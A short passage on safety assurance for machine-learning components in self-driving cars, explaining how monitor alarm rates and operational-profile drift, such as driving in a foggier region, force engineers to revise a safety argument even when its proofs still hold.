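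The manufacturer should also track how often each monitor raises an alarm. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* suggests updating the operational profile from live data and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes. If the cars start operating in a foggier region and the share of driving beyond the proved limit doubles to 4%, the share that goes unnoticed also doubles, to 0.2%. The engineers then have to revise the argument, even though every proof in it is still correct.
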